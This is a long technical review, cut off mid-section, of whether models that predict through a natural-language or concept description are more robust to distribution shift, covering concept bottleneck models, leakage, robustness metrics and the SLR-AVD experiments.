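# Predicting from a natural-language description: does it make models more robust to distribution shift?

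## Predicting from a description: terms and kinds of shift

A natural-language bottleneck is a machine-learning design in which a model first turns its input into a description and then predicts the answer from that description alone. The description may be ordinary sentences or a list of scores on named concepts such as "curved beak". Researchers most often justify the design by saying that people can read and correct the description. Some also expect it to help with distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. They reason that a description keeps what matters for the answer and drops details that change between training and use. Others reply that the describing step fails under the same shifts, that unwanted information gets into the description anyway, or that any benefit comes from training on language and would appear without the bottleneck.

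The running example is a model that has to name a bird's species from a photograph. In the training photographs, each species tends to appear in one kind of place, such as ducks on water and cuckoos in woodland, but in the test photographs they appear in different places. The background is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in training but not after the shift. A model that relied on the background will make mistakes on the test photographs. The dispute is over whether a model that had to describe the bird before naming it will make fewer.

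### The strict design

Let x be the input (the photograph), d the description and y the label (the species). Direct prediction goes from x to y. The strict bottleneck goes x → d → y. A describer g turns the photograph into a description, and a predictor f turns the description into a species. The whole model is f(g(x)), the form used in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Two photographs with the same description must therefore get the same prediction, so a new background cannot change the prediction unless it changes the description.

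Two looser arrangements resemble this one. In the first, the predictor receives the photograph as well as the description, (x, d) → y, and the direct path from photograph to label is a side channel. In the second, the model learns to produce both the description and the label from the same internal features, so the description influences training but the model does not predict the label from it. Koh and colleagues ran this "multitask" version as a control, which separates the effect of learning the concepts from the effect of having to predict through them.

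The two parts of a strict model can also be trained independently, sequentially or jointly. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept values and the describer learns separately. In sequential training, the describer learns first, and the predictor then learns from the describer's output, including its errors. Joint training adjusts both at once, so it can move the describer's scores away from the true concept values if that helps identify the species.

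### Four forms of description

The oldest form of description is a list of scores on concepts that people chose in advance. A model that predicts from such a list is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh and colleagues built one for birds using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Their describer scores each attribute, and their predictor, a single linear layer, learns to predict the species from those scores. The predictor never receives the photograph. However, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points to several CBMs that also give the predictor an unconstrained representation of the input, usually because the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs.

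CBMs of this kind need training photographs annotated with the attributes. In a second form, which needs no such annotation, researchers write descriptors in words and measure how well each one fits the image. They mostly do this with CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to give similar outputs for an image and its own text, and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. The similarity between any image and any text can then serve as a score. The simplest way to name a bird is to compare the photograph with each species name and take the best match.

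Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which features distinguish each category in a photograph. They then scored each category by the average fit of these descriptors, rather than by the fit of its bare name. The text they gave CLIP still put the category name before each descriptor, so a high score for a hen with a beak may come as much from "hen" as from the beak. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, removed the class names from GPT-3's sentences and trained a linear layer on the CLIP scores. In both systems, the last step gets information about the image only through similarity scores.

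In practice, though, the concept scores may retain nearly all the information in the image features. Such a model is usually compared with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the internal features of a frozen network with no description in between. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent CBMs compute their scores as a linear function of the image features and then apply a second linear function to get the label. Two linear functions in a row amount to one, so such a model is equivalent to a linear probe, or to a restricted one if it has very few concepts. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law, these models still scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. A list of concept names therefore does not prove that the bottleneck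 has any effect.

The third form is free text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) had a frozen image-and-language model write several captions for each picture, replaced any class names with a neutral phrase such as "the object", and trained a text classifier on the result. The classifier sees only the text, so it can't use anything the captions omit. Udo and Koshinaka (2024), who classified photographs of disasters from captions in *Reading Is Believing*, give an example of this problem. One captioner described a hurricane picture by mentioning an oil rig and fog but not the rough waves, and the text classifier answered "not disaster". They also averaged the caption-based answer with that of an ordinary image classifier, which raised accuracy but reopened the side channel, since the image classifier sees the pixels.

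The fourth form, chain of thought, is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A model asked about the bird might note the long tail and curved beak, consider two species, and settle on one. The model usually has access to the photograph both while it writes and while it answers, so the arrangement is (x, d) → y and the final answer need not depend on the written steps. The steps would be a strict bottleneck only if a separate predictor received them without the photograph.

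### Soft scores, hard values and leakage

A predictor can receive a concept score as a soft score, such as a probability of 0.87 that the beak is curved, or as a hard value, which is the yes or no left after applying a threshold. A soft score can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose the describer gives curved-beaked birds a score of 0.91 when the background is water and 0.87 when it is a wood. Both become "yes" as hard values, but a predictor that receives the soft scores can learn that 0.91 tends to indicate water, and hence a water bird. It is then using the background, even though the list of concepts never mentions it. Leakage is information that a description carries beyond what its words or concept names mean.

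Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. They removed every four and five from the data, trained a describer to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using those scores. The true value of both concepts is always "no", so the predictor should have done no better than chance, but it reached 69% accuracy. Joint training was not the cause, because the describer was trained before the odd-even task was introduced. The predictor could succeed because the probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance is a good clue to which other digit the image shows.

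Hard values prevent this kind of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the amount by which soft scores reduce uncertainty about the label once the hard values are known: I(y; soft | hard) = H(y | hard) − H(y | soft, hard), where H stands for uncertainty. On artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy from soft scores and near-chance accuracy (about 50%) from hard ones. Another check is to replace the model's scores with the true concept values, which should raise accuracy. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this raised accuracy for three designs but sharply lowered it for a fourth, whose predictor had relied on class information in the continuous scores.

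Hard values only partly solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the data than one would expect. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem with CUB in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. In the usual version of the dataset, every photograph of a species has the same attribute list and no two species share a list, so the list identifies the species. A describer could recognise the species from any cue and then fill in the matching attributes, and thresholding the scores does not prevent this.

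Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that when the concept list is incomplete, as it nearly always is, some leakage is necessary for good accuracy and can be harmless. His argument concerns accuracy and the ability to correct concepts by hand. For distribution shift, the important concern is that leaked information includes spurious cues. He accepts this concern but treats it as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to answer it.

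A caption can also pass on a spurious cue without any leakage. For example, "A brown bird beside a lake" mentions the background, so a text classifier can learn to rely on the word "lake" just as an image classifier relies on the water.

### Kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers several different changes, and a description might help with one and not another.

Corruption degrades the image without changing the scene. The correct description of a bird stays the same, for example, but its beak becomes harder to see. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage, at increasing strength, to the test photographs of ImageNet, the most widely used collection for image classification. *Seeing in Words* (2023), an early paper on free-text bottlenecks, used similar corruptions.

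In the running example, the shift is a spurious cue that reverses. Koh and colleagues built a version of this shift by pasting CUB birds onto new backgrounds. The birds are as clear as before, but the link between background and species no longer holds, so a model that used the link does worse than one that ignored the background.

A shift to a new site is less clearly defined, because several things may change at once and nobody has a full list of them. Between two hospitals, for example, the scanner, the patients and the staff's habits may all differ a little. For birds, the equivalent would be photographs from another continent, taken with different cameras in different light.

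Another kind of shift combines familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model may have seen red wings and hooked beaks, but never on the same bird. Menon and Vondrick ran a related test with two categories that became known only after CLIP's training: the word game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. Searching with descriptors found all the pictures of both, while searching by name found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of those of the *Ever Given*. These results are only illustrative, because the test covered just two categories with a handful of pictures each.

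Finally, in an adversarial attack, someone deliberately searches for a change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model fail. Unlike random noise, this change is the worst case the attacker can find for a particular model. The describer is the obvious target in a bottleneck.

Robustness to one kind of shift is poor evidence of robustness to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as corruptions and adversarial attacks, often carried over little or not at all to shifts that arise naturally between datasets.

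### How to measure robustness

The simplest measure is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the share of correct answers on the shifted data. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the same figure on new data of the kind the model was trained on. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OOD accuracy and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy as separate measures. Researchers call accuracy under deliberate attack "robust accuracy". *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that this figure depends heavily on how the tester sets up the attack.

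The gap is easy to misread. Take two invented bird classifiers, one direct and one with a bottleneck:

| | Direct model | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| OOD accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Gap (points) | 35 | 12 |
| OOD accuracy as a share of ID accuracy | 63% | 83% |

The bottleneck model has a much smaller gap, but it names fewer birds correctly in both settings. Its gap shrank because its ID accuracy fell by 25 points while its OOD accuracy fell by only 2. Dividing one accuracy by the other, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) does for corrupted and attacked images, also makes the model look misleadingly robust. This matters here because a bottleneck that discards useful information will often lower ID accuracy.

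A fairer comparison holds ID accuracy equal. Across ordinary models, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy closely, so Taori and colleagues fit a curve to that relation. They define a model's effective robustness as its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy the curve predicts from its ID accuracy. If ordinary classifiers at 70% ID score 58% after the shift, the invented bottleneck model has the same small gap as they do, and its effective robustness is zero. If they score 45%, its effective robustness is 13 points, but it is still 2 points less accurate on the shifted photographs than the direct model it would replace. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a modification brings, and they want both to be positive. In practice, one can be positive while the other is negative. On one test built from video frames, models trained to resist adversarial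 attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but those based on the common ResNet-50 network averaged 8.5 points less OOD accuracy than the same network without that training.

Comparing models at equal ID accuracy can mislead when they were trained on different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test came from YFCC. Much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared when the comparison accounted for both test sets. Many bottleneck models are built on CLIP, so they differ from a classifier trained only on ImageNet in training data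 as well as design.

Differences in training method can also make a comparison misleading. Fine-tuning trains all of a pretrained network's parameters on the new task, while a linear probe trains only the last layer. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that, averaged over ten shifts, fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy than linear probing (85% versus 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% versus 66%). Fine-tuning did better on both when the shift was small. A bottleneck built on frozen features could therefore beat a fine-tuned network by 7 points after a shift with no help from the description. A linear probe on the same frozen network is the better baseline, since it shares the bottleneck model's features and pretraining data.

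## The case that descriptions generalise better

Researchers who expect descriptions to help with distribution shift give four reasons. A correct description stays the same when irrelevant parts of the scene change. It omits most of the detail in the input. Its parts, such as "curved beak", recur across many classes, so a model learns them in varied settings and can recombine them in new cases. And it uses words, which people developed to mark properties useful for prediction. Feng, Bair and Kolter (2023), in *Text Descriptions Are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning*, state the first two reasons as claims about information and try to measure them, so their work is the most direct test of the case.

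### Invariance and compression

Let Z be the representation the predictor receives, such as a description, and let Y be the label. Their mutual information, I(Z;Y), is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. If half of the bird photographs come from a lake and half from a wood, the uncertainty about the place is one bit, as for a fair coin toss. A description that always reveals the place has one bit of mutual information with it. The description "long tail, curved beak" has none if it is equally common in both places.

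According to the invariance argument, a good representation Z has high mutual information with the label Y, I(Z;Y), and low mutual information with the domain A, I(Z;A), where the domain is the dataset or site that an input came from. Some researchers combine the two into one goal, maximising I(Z;Y) − λI(Z;A), where λ sets the penalty for revealing the domain. The idea comes from work on causality, which holds that a predictor should rely on the causes of the label rather than on features that merely accompany it. Feng and colleagues expect descriptions to meet this goal because a large change in an image should make only a small change in its meaning. They accept that invariance alone does not guarantee good OOD accuracy. For example, an empty description is perfectly invariant but contains no information about the label.

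Under the compression argument, the representation should also have low mutual information with the input, I(X;Z). If a description leaves out the ripples on the water, the predictor cannot learn to depend on them. Feng and colleagues cite a bound on generalisation error, the difference between a model's error on its training data and on new data. For n training examples, this difference is at most √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. Each extra bit of mutual information doubles the 2^I(X;Z) term. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.10 for a representation that keeps 10 bits. For one that keeps 20 bits, it is above 3, which puts no limit on an error rate because error rates cannot exceed 1.

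However, the bound assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives a better bound for CBMs trained to compress than for ordinary CBMs, but under the same assumption. Compression helps after a shift only if it discards the details that change.

The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, is that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else: I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. A description computed from a photograph therefore can't contain more information about the species or the place than the photograph does. The case for descriptions depends on the description losing much more information about the place than about the species. The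 inequality doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked for each kind of description.

### Reuse and human vocabulary

Many species have curved beaks. Even if each species appears in only one kind of place, curved beaks appear in several, so they are less strongly linked to any one place than each species is. Koh and colleagues used this reuse argument to explain the results of their background-swapping test. They had kept only attributes that occur in at least ten species, which ensures some variety.

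Reusing attributes across species can make a spurious cue harder to learn, but it cannot remove the cue. If the place identifies the species in the training data, it also identifies every attribute of that species. A describer could still learn the list of ten or more places where curved beaks occur, though such a list is harder to learn than a single place.

Attributes can also be reused in new combinations. *Visual Genome* (2016), which introduced a large collection of annotated images, gives the example "yellow and brown spotted with long neck", a description from which a person who has never seen a giraffe could pick one out. Koh and colleagues note that concept-based models had mostly been popular for learning from a few examples, because shared concepts might carry over to unseen cases.

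The fourth argument addresses a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give different predictions for emeralds first examined from that date on. We need some further principle to decide which properties to project onto new cases. Goodman's answer was to project "green" because it has a long record of successful use in predictions and "grue" has none.

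The same problem arises if every curved-beaked bird in the training photographs stands among trees, because "has a curved beak" and "has a curved beak and stands among trees" then fit the data equally well. In English, the first phrase is short and familiar, while the second is clumsy. A model that has to describe its inputs in ordinary words is thus biased towards properties that people have found worth naming. Learning with latent language, in which a model fits a new task by searching for a sentence that explains its examples, is meant to use the same bias.

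Many spurious cues have ordinary names too, which weakens this argument. People have made predictions as successfully with "lake" as with "beak". Vocabulary can rule out grue-like mixtures, but it can't determine which familiar property matters for a task. Someone still has to choose the concepts, and Koh and colleagues write that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

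### SLR-AVD: an attempt to measure the benefit

Feng and colleagues' method is called SLR-AVD ("sparse logistic regression using augmented visual descriptors"). They used GPT-3 to generate a long list of descriptions of each class and put each one in the form "[class] which has [feature]". They then added one averaged prompt per class, built from templates such as "a photo of the small [class]". For ImageNet this gave 6,804 texts, or about seven per class. They used CLIP to score each photograph against every text, then trained a linear classifier on the scores. The training penalty sets most of the classifier's weights to zero, so each class depends on relatively few texts.

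To test invariance, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and two later datasets with the same classes, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The domain A was the dataset an image came from. They estimated mutual information for CLIP's image embedding (the list of numbers CLIP computes from an image) and for the text scores. As the argument requires, the scores had much less estimated information than the embedding about the dataset and the input image, but nearly as much about the label.

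The accuracy results also look favourable at first. Feng and colleagues compared SLR-AVD with a linear probe on the same CLIP embeddings, using 1 to 32 labelled photographs per class. They averaged accuracy over ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, which include sketches, artworks and unusually hard photographs. SLR-AVD's lead ranged from 6.2 points with 32 photographs per class to 10.48 points with two.

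The more detailed results allow a comparison at equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy. They also include zero-shot classification, in which CLIP matches photographs to class names without training on ImageNet labels. The weights of a "mixed" classifier are an average of the trained weights and the zero-shot weights.

| Classifier | ImageNet (ID), % | Average of five shifted sets (OOD), % |
|---|---|---|
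| Zero-shot, class names only | 68.78 | 58.66 |
| Linear probe, 32 photographs per class | 71.15 | 49.41 |
| SLR-AVD, 16 photographs per class | 71.40 | 53.79 |
| SLR-AVD, 32 photographs per class | 73.67 | 56.35 |
| Linear probe, 32 photographs, mixed | 74.22 | 58.34 |
| SLR-AVD, 32 photographs, mixed | 74.26 | 59.25 |

SLR-AVD, the description-based classifier, and the linear probe both have in-distribution accuracy close to 71%, but SLR-AVD is 4.4 points better on the shifted sets. Since they are about equally accurate in distribution, this gap shows that SLR-AVD is more robust. However, both do worse on the shifted sets than the zero-shot classifier, which was not distorted by training on ImageNet.

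Every text in SLR-AVD contains a class name, so the method starts with information that the linear probe has to learn from a few photographs. Mixing in the zero-shot weights gives the probe that information too, and SLR-AVD's advantage then falls to 0.9 points at an in-distribution accuracy of about 74%. If each method uses the mixture that does best on the shifted sets, the advantage is 0.3 to 0.4 points, however many photographs per class were used for training. Class names seem to account for most of the original gap.

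Without training, the GPT-3 descriptors did worse than class names alone. When Feng and colleagues used them as a zero-shot classifier, accuracy was about 3 points lower on ImageNet, at 65.89%, and about 4 points lower on average on the shifted sets. Some of the descriptors are also odd descriptions of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the texts with the largest weights for aeroplanes included "overhead storage bins", and those for horses included "temperament" and "intelligence".

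Feng and colleagues also compared their method with standard fine-tuning, again mixing the trained and zero-shot weights. For their method, they fine-tuned the image encoder together with the weights that the sparse classifier had kept. It beat standard fine-tuning on the shifted sets by 0.88 points with one photograph per class, 0.73 with two and 0.64 with four. The gain on ordinary ImageNet was about twice as large, at 1.43 to 1.62 points. Standard fine-tuning was slightly ahead on ObjectNet, one of the shifted sets, with two and four photographs per class. The results on the shifted sets are somewhat optimistic for both methods, because Feng and colleagues chose the best mixture separately for each method and dataset.

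### Can the scores have lost the information?

There is a mathematical difficulty with the information estimates. Let z be CLIP's embedding of an image and U a matrix with one row for each text. The scores are h = Uz. If U has full column rank, meaning that its rows between them cover every dimension of the embedding, the scores determine the embedding exactly:

z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀh.

The data processing inequality then implies that computing h from z cannot add information, and neither can computing z from h. So h and z have the same mutual information with the label, the domain and the image.

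CLIP ViT-B/16, the model in the main experiments, produces embeddings of 512 numbers. The ImageNet matrix therefore has 512 columns and 6,804 rows, one for each text, so it very probably has full column rank. For CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues ran a related test with 100 descriptors per class, or about 1,000 in total, also well above 512. With that many texts, the true information about the dataset cannot have fallen. It could have fallen with the ten class-name scores alone, which they measured separately and which had the lowest estimates of all.

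The compression estimate has another problem. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in deterministic networks with common activation functions, the mutual information between the input and an internal layer is either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the network's weights. For example, if no two of 10,000 test images have exactly the same scores, both the scores and the embedding identify the image, and each has mutual information with it of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

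The estimates came from SMILE, a method that trains a neural network to estimate how much more likely two values are to occur together than if they were unrelated. Song and Ermon (2019) introduced it in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. They also checked existing estimators on images for basic properties such as the data processing inequality, and none passed every check. Estimators of the same general type as SMILE did badly when the true mutual information was high, failing to give twice the value for two independent copies of the same data. A difference between two estimates may therefore come from the estimator.

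A more generous reading is that the domain was harder for the network to extract from the scores than from the embedding. Xu and colleagues define "usable information" as the reduction in uncertainty that a limited family of predictors can achieve. Unlike mutual information, it can rise or fall when a computation only rearranges the data. For example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Similarly, the text scores could make the species easy to find and the dataset hard to find, even though both remain fully recoverable.

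Yet SLR-AVD's predictor is linear, so with this many texts it can express the same rules as a linear probe, as Tapli and colleagues observed of similar models. The two methods differ in how they penalise weights, with SLR-AVD favouring rules that use few texts and the linear probe favouring small weights on the embedding's unnamed dimensions. The texts thus bias SLR-AVD towards rules that are short when written in words. This fits the argument from human vocabulary much better than the arguments from invariance or compression, and Feng and colleagues themselves conclude that semantics serves as "a strong robust prior".

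The arguments from invariance and compression require a description that loses information, which depends partly on the number of texts. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3's attributes with random words for classifying the CUB birds. With 512 texts, random words did as well as real attributes, but with 64, their accuracy dropped sharply. The embeddings of random texts point in nearly unrelated directions, so scoring an image against 512 of them preserves almost everything in its 512-number embedding, whatever the texts mean. A selected set of 32 attributes reached 60.3% accuracy on the 200 species, close to the 60.9% of an earlier method that used 200 attributes. The meaning of the texts starts to matter when there are few of them, but these experiments did not test distribution shift.

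Having fewer texts than dimensions does not guarantee that information is lost either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if embeddings use only m of their d dimensions, m or more random scores are enough to reconstruct them exactly, even after a reversible squashing function such as tanh. If CLIP's embeddings of bird photographs effectively varied in only 100 dimensions, about 100 soft scores could carry all of their information, including information about the background.

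### Learning from fewer examples

Koh and colleagues offer a different kind of mathematical support. They analyse a simple case in which the input x has d independent, normally distributed components, k concepts are linear functions of x plus noise with variance σC², and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σY². The bottleneck model learns one regression from input to concepts and another from concepts to label. The standard model learns a single regression from input to label. The excess error of each is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows,

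excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input components, σY² = 4 and σC² = 1, the ratio is at most (0.01 × 4 + 1)/5 = 0.208, so the bottleneck has at most about a fifth of the excess error. Excess error in this setting is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the bottleneck needs about a fifth as many to do equally well. This advantage depends on the concepts having little noise. If the two noise variances are swapped, the bound rises to 0.802.

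The bottleneck model has an advantage because it learns only k weights from the noisy labels and the rest from cleaner concept annotations, which the standard model isn't trained on. Koh and colleagues found a similar benefit in practice when grading arthritis from knee X-rays, where a bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the data matched a standard model trained on all of it. For birds, the standard model and the jointly trained bottleneck were more accurate than the other bottleneck models at every amount of data, and the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the standard model when data were scarce.

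The bound gives no reason to expect robustness, because it is about learning from few examples and assumes that the test data come from the training distribution. With enough data, both models in this analysis learn the same linear rule from input to label, so they would make the same mistakes after any shift. When training data are scarce, a bottleneck could still do better after a shift because it has learned the rule more accurately.

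### Theory that allows for a shift

Recent theory gives more detail on when restricting a model's view of the input helps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language model to solve a problem in steps. In ordinary chain of thought, the model sees everything written so far. A recursive model works on each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer. The paper is about written computation, but its central argument also applies to a predictor that receives only a description.

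The argument assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. Seeing the full context does little harm on new data of the same kind, because a model that sees everything can imitate one that sees only the relevant part. But the shortest rule may be a shortcut that fails on other data. Suppose a model must recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, but trains only on strings of up to four symbols. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits every training example and fails on every longer string of the right form. Hiding irrelevant context rules out the shortcuts that depend on it.

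Yang and colleagues prove that if the correct answer depends only on the visible part of the input, and the model uses only that part and answers its training examples correctly, then it will be correct on any new input whose visible part appeared in training. In their experiments, a recursive model and a chain-of-thought model with the same six-layer design evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. Both were at least 99.6% accurate on problems no longer than those in training. On problems 1.5 to 2 times the maximum training length, the recursive model was still 99.6% accurate, while the chain-of-thought model was 14.2% accurate. Beyond five times the maximum training length, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%, because some individual subproblems had become longer than any it had trained on.

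For birds, the guarantee would cover a familiar description on a new background. It would not cover a new description made of familiar parts, such as red wings and a hooked beak that had never occurred together, because the predictor would have to combine those parts correctly. The two systems also hide context differently. The recursive model uses a fixed procedure that always selects the visible part correctly, whereas a describer is a trained network whose output may change with a new background.

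Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a learned describer's error on a new dataset is at most the sum of its error on the old one, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two datasets apart, and terms for limited data and for the best error achievable on both. The describer can fail even if "curved beak" means the same thing in both datasets, because curved beaks may look different to the network.

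Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, bound the final error of a concept-based model after a shift. The bound adds the model's error on the original data when given the true concepts, the difference between the two domains' concept representations, the lowest combined error any single predictor could achieve on both domains, and a penalty for mistakes in predicting the concepts. They used unlabelled images from the new domain to train the representations to match, rather than relying on the concepts to be invariant already. They allowed some mismatch because a concept may be more common in one domain than the other. In their example, 19% of birds in one domain are mainly brown, against 17% in the other, so forcing the concept scores to match exactly would make some of them wrong.

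Both bounds are upper limits on error, so neither shows that a bottleneck does better than direct prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues build on a general result that applies to any representation, with or without concepts, and add a term for concept mistakes. A concept-based model can do better only if its representations differ less between the domains, or make the label easier to predict, by enough to outweigh those mistakes.

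## The case that they do not

Critics of natural-language bottlenecks make two arguments. The first is that a bottleneck only moves the problem to the describer, which is itself a trained network. Noise or an unfamiliar background can cause errors in the describer just as in a direct model, and the predictor then works from a wrong description. The second is that language can make models more robust, but through training on captions and concept labels, which shape what a network learns. A network trained this way can still take the photograph as input, so on this view, making it predict from text alone adds nothing and often reduces accuracy.

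### A bottleneck can only steer learning

Both arguments start from the fact that a bottleneck model f(g(x)), which takes in a photograph x and returns a species y, is itself a function from x to y. A direct model with enough capacity could compute the same function, and it would then give the same answer on every photograph, shifted or not. By the data processing inequality, the description can't add information about the photograph. A bottleneck can therefore make a model more robust only by changing which function training finds, either by ruling out some functions or by adding supervision such as attribute labels.

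Steering of this kind can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), learners must reproduce a calculation with many steps. The number of examples they need doesn't depend on the number of steps if they see every intermediate step, but it can grow in proportion to the number of steps if they see only the final answers.

It can also increase the number of examples a model needs. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task in which a single step can be made arbitrarily hard to learn, but the answer after two steps is the same whatever rule governs the step. A model that learns to predict the answer directly therefore needs no examples, while one that has to learn the step correctly may need a great many. Similarly, a bird model would waste examples if it had to learn beak shapes for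 a task in which beaks never affect the answer. Both results concern the number of examples needed when training and test data come from the same source, so they don't show whether a bottleneck helps or hurts under distribution shift.

### Errors in the description

Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) observed in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* that attributes are often harder to learn than the categories they describe. Some attributes occur together, so a network can't learn from pictures of furry brown bears which part of the pattern is "furry" and which is "brown". Some attributes also look very different on different things, as with a bumpy road and a bumpy rash.

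Errors also compound. Suppose a description has ten concepts, the describer gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The describer then gets all ten right for 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of photographs. If a shift lowers its accuracy on each concept by 10 points, to 85%, it gets all ten right for only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, a drop of 40 points.

However, most predictors don't need a fully correct description. They add up evidence from many concepts, so one wrong concept lowers the total for the right species without necessarily putting another species ahead. Suppose two species differ on all ten concepts, and the predictor picks the one that matches more of them. At 85% accuracy per concept, at least six of the ten are right about 99% of the time, which is enough to pick the right species. This protection disappears if the species differ on only one concept, because the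 predictor is then right at most 85% of the time. It also weakens if the errors are not independent. Blur, for example, may cause errors in most of a photograph's concepts at once.

In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, the independently trained describer got 3.4% of attributes wrong. If errors on different attributes were independent, it would have got all 112 right for only about 2% of photographs, yet the model named 76% of the birds correctly. This is probably partly because the errors cluster on difficult photographs, and partly because the predictor can still name a bird correctly when some attributes are wrong.

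The form of the predictor also affects robustness. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, compared a weighted sum of concept scores with a predictor that stores one ideal yes-or-no list per class and picks the class whose list is closest to the scores. When they pushed up to half of the scores, chosen at random, to the wrong side of 0.5, both predictors lost accuracy, but the closest-list predictor remained more accurate on birds, skin lesions and everyday objects. They suggest this is because a weighted sum magnifies an error in a heavily weighted concept.

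Random errors are a mild test, because a real shift may damage the concepts that the predictor relies on most. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found this kind of damage when they flipped concept labels in the training data. With 40% of the labels flipped, average concept accuracy on the CUB birds fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, but species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. About a quarter of the concepts accounted for nearly all of the drop in concept accuracy. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in that quarter.

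The fall to 4.0% overstates the effect of a describer's errors alone, because the predictor had also learned from the damaged scores. Even when Park and colleagues replaced every concept with its true value, accuracy rose only to 53.1%. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy when a few concepts were wrong. Still, average concept accuracy is a poor guide to how well the whole model will do.

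Jayaraman and Grauman trained the predictor to account for the attribute detectors' mistakes. If the detector for "grey" responds to only 60% of grey things, their predictor allows for 40% of elephants not being detected as grey. They estimated the error rates from labelled validation images, so the method becomes less reliable when a shift changes those rates.

### Three failure modes

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) studies CBMs built on frozen CLIP-like networks and distinguishes two kinds of shift. A low-level shift, such as blur, should not change the distribution of concept scores. A concept-level shift, such as a change of background, changes the scores but should not change the predictions. A CBM can fail to meet these standards in three ways.

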